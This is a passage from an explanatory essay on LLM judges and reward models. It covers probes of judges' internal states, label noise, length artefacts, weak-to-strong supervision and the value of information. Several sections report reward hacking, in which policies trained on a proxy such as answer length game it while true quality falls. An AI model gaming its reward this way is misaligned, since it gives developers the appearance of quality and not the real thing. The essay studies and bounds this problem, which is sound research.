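Developers also use language models as judges, to pick the better of two answers or rate a single answer. A judge's verdict, like a reward model's score, may express only part of the information in its internal states. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compared verdicts with internal states, using 64 open-weight evaluators and 14 datasets.

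In the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, the answer that looks better on the surface is actually worse. The verdicts of 50 judges on these pairs agreed with the human label 45.6% of the time on average, even when the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Probes trained on the same judges' internal states reached 84.6% agreement.

Much of that gap could be due to length, since always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probes. The probes still reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 50.7% when the labels were shuffled. A reader whose confidence matched its accuracy would get 0.38 bits at 84.6% and 0.10 bits at 68.6%. The judges' states contain some readable information about quality that is missing from their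 verdicts, but far less than the 84.6% accuracy suggests.

The advantage also depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | How well length predicts the human label | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe on internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 0.80 | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 54.5% | 54.8% |
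| PKU-Safe | 0.51 | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Where length was uninformative, the probes did better than the verdicts on PKU-Safe, about the same on JudgeBench and worse on HH-RLHF. They had no advantage on two other tasks in which judges rated one answer at a time. The probes, unlike the judges, had learned from human labels on the same benchmark, so part of the difference may reflect what each benchmark's labels favor. The 68.6% is therefore more informative than the 84.6% for a developer who wants to know whether a judge has preserved the intended target.

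Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that a probe can predict the human label from a judge's states, that changing the states changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information the probe found. They establish only the first two. In 41 judges, they replaced internal states partway through a run with states from a different run. This began to change the verdict reliably at a median of 58% of the way through the network, but a simple readout of the states did not match the final verdict until about 91%. They suggest that the middle layers hold the decision in a form that later layers can use but a linear readout cannot yet recover, much as in model A. Probing did not produce larger gains in judges whose verdicts could be changed earlier.

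The requested output format can also affect what information reaches the verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced which internal connections affected the ratings in five open-weight models. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between a high and a low rating.

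Some of these connections served both numerical ratings and yes/no answers, while others, mostly in later layers, served only one format. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the models compute a shared judgement and then convert it unreliably into the requested format. A developer who compares only the final answers may therefore underestimate the shared judgement, although it can still be wrong about what people meant.

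The internal states of judge models contain biases as well as judgements of quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) finds that irrelevant cues, such as claims about who wrote an answer, have a visible effect on these states. Shifting the states in one direction reproduced biased scoring on inputs without such cues, and shifting them in the opposite direction restored normal scoring on inputs with them. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

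*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained linear probes on the internal states of four judge models to predict, before each model gave its verdict, whether swapping the order of the answers would change it. Probes trained on JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench without further training. A developer could use them to send doubtful comparisons to a person, although the paper does not claim that the signal the probes detect causes the verdict to change.

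## Can a signal be usable and still miss what people meant?

A signal can be usable and still miss what people meant. A measurement of usable information depends on the target, the examples used and log loss, and any of these can differ from what a developer cares about. The target is the most common problem, because developers usually measure against the recorded labels they already have.

### Bits about the label

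Suppose labellers always choose the longer of two answers, and the longer answer is more accurate half the time. Length then gives a reader 1 bit about the recorded label Y and 0 bits about the intended target T. A reward model trained on these labels could predict new labels perfectly while picking the more accurate answer no better than chance. The length artefacts in real preference datasets are a milder form of this problem.

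The best reply is that this is a fault in how people use the measure, and Shannon information has the same fault when they measure it against labels. Developers can measure against T instead, but that requires knowing T for at least some examples, and in practice they have to use a stand-in.

One option is to have experts label a sample again. This assumes that the experts judge the quality the developer wants judged, and that they don't share the original labellers' mistakes. Independent mistakes make a signal look worse than it is. If experts are right 90% of the time, a signal that reveals T perfectly carries only 0.531 bits about their labels. Shared mistakes can make a signal look better than it is. Suppose experts recognise the more accurate answer in 80% of pairs and pick the more confident-sounding one in the rest. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, they pick the confident answer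 60% of the time, so tone carries 0.029 bits about their labels even though it carries none about accuracy.

Experts should also judge each pair from scratch instead of confirming an existing label. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that human annotators and AI judges both failed to notice when researchers had swapped their preferences.

Another option is to use tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that a computer can test. This removes human error from the target, but it assumes that the model treats these tasks the same way as tasks that nobody can check. It also misses any quality that the check doesn't measure, so a program can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain.

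Researchers can also simulate the labeller by treating one model's preferences as the target, T, and training another model on a corrupted version of them, as in the InfoRM simulations that reversed a quarter of the labels. Researchers then know T for every example, but the results apply to human feedback only if the simulated errors resemble human ones, and random reversals may not.

### The gap between feedback and truth

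The choice of stand-in can change what a result means. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap*, studied how much more closely learners follow feedback than truth. They used a different stand-in for truth in each of three settings:

| Learner | Feedback | Stand-in for truth |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (2,700 runs on 30 datasets) | Training labels, some deliberately wrong | Held-out labels |
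| 292 people choosing between two options | Rewards | The option more likely to pay |
| 25 people with recorded brain activity | Whether the outcome was good | What the person had expected |

In the networks, the gap was training accuracy minus accuracy on held-out labels. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, the gap kept growing as an ordinary network memorised the errors, but it disappeared when the labels were clean. Across 150 combinations of dataset and model, those with larger gaps tended to have lower held-out accuracy.

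The 292 people chose between an option that paid 75% of the time and one that paid 25% of the time, and the two swapped places periodically. After a swap, people's choices came to match the feedback sooner than they came to match the better option. The gap between the two kinds of match peaked within about five choices and closed after 15–20. People with larger gaps recovered faster, the reverse of the pattern in the networks. Schonfeld and Wisnia report a positive gap in all 292 people, but their measure sums the gap only where it is above zero, so random variation alone would make it positive.

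The brain recordings are the weakest evidence about truth. The researchers could not decode the true state of the task from brain activity after the feedback, so they used the person's earlier expectation instead. Even that was barely decodable, with scores of 0.541 and 0.545, where 0.5 is chance. A gap here means that feedback outweighed a prior belief that may have been wrong.

Schonfeld and Wisnia explain all three gaps with a model of a learner that tracks feedback at a fast rate and truth at a slow one. If the world changes by an amount Δ, then t steps later

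gap = Δ × (e^(−slow rate × t) − e^(−fast rate × t))

The gap is positive unless the two rates are equal. If the fast rate is ten times the slow one, the gap peaks at 70% of Δ. Their claim that the gap is inevitable follows from their assumption that the learner tracks truth more slowly. The formula also has no term for noise, so it does not explain why clean labels removed the gap in the networks.

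Ranking signals by bits leaves out the network's design, which can affect how much the network learns from them. If 40% of yes/no labels are reversed, each label carries 0.029 bits about the truth, whichever network learns from it. But networks with a sparse bottleneck, which limits how much they can memorise, were more accurate than ordinary ones on 93% of the 30 datasets when 40% of labels were wrong. They had no reliable advantage when the labels were clean.

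### When the policy changes the answers

Suppose a developer does measure against the intended target. The figure still describes only the answers they measured, and training changes the answers.

Suppose the longer answer is better in 90% of training pairs. A reader that sees only which answer is longer gives it a 90% chance of being better and extracts 0.531 bits about quality. A policy trained on this reader's scores then learns to lengthen every answer, good or bad, until the longer of two answers is better only half the time. If the developer leaves the reader unchanged, it still gives the longer answer a 90% chance and averages −0.74 bits, like the earlier reader that had to put 90% on labels decided by coin flips. The usable information in length is now zero rather than negative, because the best rule is to ignore length.

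Usable information and Shannon information between length and quality both fall from 0.531 bits before the change to zero after it, so switching measures would not have helped. The frozen reader stops being useful well before the link between length and quality disappears. Once the longer answer is better in only 73% of pairs, the reader's predictions score no better than even odds, although a retrained reader could still extract 0.16 bits.

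The developer can address this by labeling some of the new policy's answers and measuring again. Detecting a change this large takes few labels. For example, the developer could label 20 new pairs and treat the link as broken if the longer answer is better in fewer than 15. This rule gives a false alarm about 1% of the time if the longer answer is still better in 90% of pairs, and misses the problem about 2% of the time if that rate has fallen to 50%. The developer could use an outlier test like InfoRM's to decide when to collect the labels.

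But a high figure on the new answers doesn't rule out harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards in four simulated environments and found reward hacking even where the correlation was strongly positive. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for early ones, but still high. Correlation and information both describe how two quantities vary together across a policy's outputs. If every answer becomes worse by the same amount, neither changes, so the developer also has to track average quality.

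Information measured before training can still support a limited guarantee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a *base policy*, such as the chatbot before RLHF. The proxy is hackable if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In one simulation, a designer rewards average vehicle speed to shorten commutes. Higher speed and shorter commutes correlate under normal driving, but the correlation breaks down when a policy optimises speed. *Correlated Proxies* reports the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF.

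The guarantee depends on the correlation, r, and on how far the policy moves. One measure of movement is χ², the average over the base policy's outputs of (new probability / old probability − 1)². With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

This is because the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a leftover that is uncorrelated with it. The leftover has variance 1 − r², and moving the policy by χ² can raise the leftover's average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any further rise in the proxy must come from the true reward. If r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by half a standard deviation, the true reward must also have risen if χ² is below 0.69. If r is 0.5, the limit for the same rise is 0.33.

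For a linear reader that predicts with a normal distribution, r² is the R² that determines usable information. More usable information on the base policy's answers therefore lets the trained policy move further from the base policy while the guarantee still holds. RLHF penalises this movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues got better true rewards by instead penalising the χ² divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the policies reach.

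*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this approach by training a policy against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, which protects against a wider range of proxy errors.

### What a mistake costs

Log loss penalizes a reader for assigning low probability to the actual outcome, but a developer usually cares about the consequences of a decision. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's medical answers are dangerous, and the developer must decide whether to release each one. Withholding a safe answer incurs a loss of 1 unit. A topic filter certifies 37.5% of answers as safe, and each remaining answer has a 16% chance of being dangerous. A keyword alarm flags 1% of answers, half of which are dangerous.

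| | Topic filter | Keyword alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon information about danger | 0.073 bits | 0.0075 bits |
| Saving per 100 answers if releasing a dangerous one costs 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Saving per 100 answers if releasing a dangerous one costs 50 | 37.5 | 0 |

The filter carries nearly ten times as many bits as the alarm. But when the penalty for a dangerous release is 5, the developer should release any answer whose chance of being dangerous is below one in six. They would release everything with or without the filter, so it is worth nothing to them, while the alarm changes what they do with 1% of answers. When the penalty is 50, they would withhold everything by default, and only the filter would lead them to release anything.

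Decision theory has a general measure that replaces log loss with whatever loss matters. For a signal Y, a target T and a loss ℓ(T, a) from taking action a, the *expected value of sample information* is

min over a of E[ℓ(T, a)] − E[min over a of E[ℓ(T, a) | Y]]

The first term is the lowest average loss without the signal, and the second is the lowest average loss when the action can depend on it. Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, show that this formula equals Shannon information when the loss is log loss. They also use the formula in place of Shannon information in the information bottleneck, to measure how useful a compressed representation is for a decision.

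*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) calls the lowest average loss without a signal a generalised entropy, and credits DeGroot with proposing such measures of uncertainty in 1962. The table gives three versions of this entropy for a yes/no target that is "yes" with probability p. It also gives the value of the familiar label that is right 90% of the time about a balanced target.

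| Loss | Uncertainty without a signal | Value of the 90% label |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | h(p) | 0.531 |
| Brier score (squared error of the stated probabilities) | 2p(1 − p) | 0.32 |
| Zero-one loss (1 for a wrong guess) | the smaller of p and 1 − p | 0.4 |

The same formula gives a utility-based version of usable information if the reader may use only certain decision rules. If the reader may use any rule, the data processing inequality still holds, so a signal computed from another is worth no more than the original for any decision. If neither signal can be computed from the other, as with the filter and the alarm, which one is worth more may depend on the decision.

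Log loss is therefore one of many decision problems, and its action is to state probabilities. Grünwald and Dawid give data compression and a form of gambling as examples where it is clearly appropriate. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes Frankel and Kamenica's 2019 result that any concave measure of uncertainty equal to zero under certainty corresponds to some decision problem.

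The best argument for measuring signals in bits is that it limits how much a signal can improve a decision. If the losses in a decision span a range B, Pinsker's inequality implies that a signal with I nats of Shannon information reduces the expected loss by at most B√(I/2). A signal with 0.01 bits cannot raise accuracy on a yes/no question by more than about 6 percentage points, and a signal with zero bits cannot improve any decision. As with channel capacity, this is only an upper limit, so a high figure does not show that a signal is useful.

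Economists disagree about whether small amounts of information are worth anything. Radner and Stiglitz argued in 1984 that the first small amount may be worth nothing, since it may not shift beliefs enough to change an action. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that, under a natural measure of the amount of information, it does have value in any non-trivial decision. But the same paper finds that this value is almost always zero if the information is the kind least useful for the decision, and a developer who knows only the number of bits can't tell which kind they have.

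Log loss is a reasonable default when the developer doesn't yet know what decisions people will make with a model's scores, because it rewards accurate probabilities, which support any later decision. Once the developer knows how much harm each wrong decision would do, they can measure the reduction in harm directly.

### What a student inherits

Ranking labels by their bits causes a further problem in training, because the trained model has to judge new answers without the labels. Suppose two labellers are each right on 90% of comparisons. One makes mistakes at random, while the other is wrong on every question about drug interactions, which make up 10% of the questions, and right on the rest. Each labeller's choices carry 0.531 bits about T, but a reader that also knew the topic could get a full bit from the second labeller by reversing the answers on drug interactions.

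With enough data, a flexible reward model would average out the careless labeller's slips but copy the other labeller's errors on every drug interaction. Even a careless labeller who is right only 80% of the time, with choices that carry 0.278 bits each, would be a better teacher than the one who gets drug interactions wrong.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse this problem for *weak-to-strong* training, in which a more capable model, the student, learns from weaker supervisors. Their students are linear learners, such as a new head on a frozen representation, and they measure error by its average square. In the simplest case, a supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't:

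supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = A + representable part

A is the error that would remain if the student learned from perfect labels. The student filters out the part of the supervisor's error that it can't represent, so a supervisor with large errors of that kind can be a better teacher than a more accurate one. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

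Li and Cai also simulated a set of supervisors and compared each one's accuracy with its value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Human errors tend to be structured, but the simulation was built to show this effect, and they leave open whether it occurs in practice. Their theory does not cover log loss or ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

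There is also evidence in favour of choosing the more accurate supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, which is the extra log loss that wrong predictions cause. They prove that

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C × √(disagreement between student and supervisor)

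where C is a constant. For a fixed target, ranking supervisors by this error is the same as ranking them by the bits that their predictions provide. A student that copies its supervisor closely must end up with nearly the same error, so the ranking is reliable for such students. It becomes less reliable as the student filters out more of what it is taught, which is the case that Li and Cai study.

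Yao and colleagues tested this on comparisons about harmlessness, with small GPT-2 and Pythia language models as supervisors and larger ones as students. A given student was generally more accurate when its supervisor was larger. These tests used the dataset's recorded preferences as the ground truth, so the students may have become better at predicting labels without coming closer to what people meant.

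Unlabelled data cannot show which supervisor to trust. Li and Cai describe two possible worlds in which each supervisor's answers to every question are the same in both worlds. A student trained on the first supervisor has a squared error 1 unit higher than that supervisor's in one world and 3 units lower in the other. The best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other.

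Clean labels settle the question, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are to choose between, not on the size of the student's representation. With m supervisors and n clean labels, the expected extra error from choosing the wrong mixture is at most

v × (m − 1) / n

where v is an upper limit on the average squared label for any given input. For five supervisors and 400 clean labels, the extra error is at most 1% of v.
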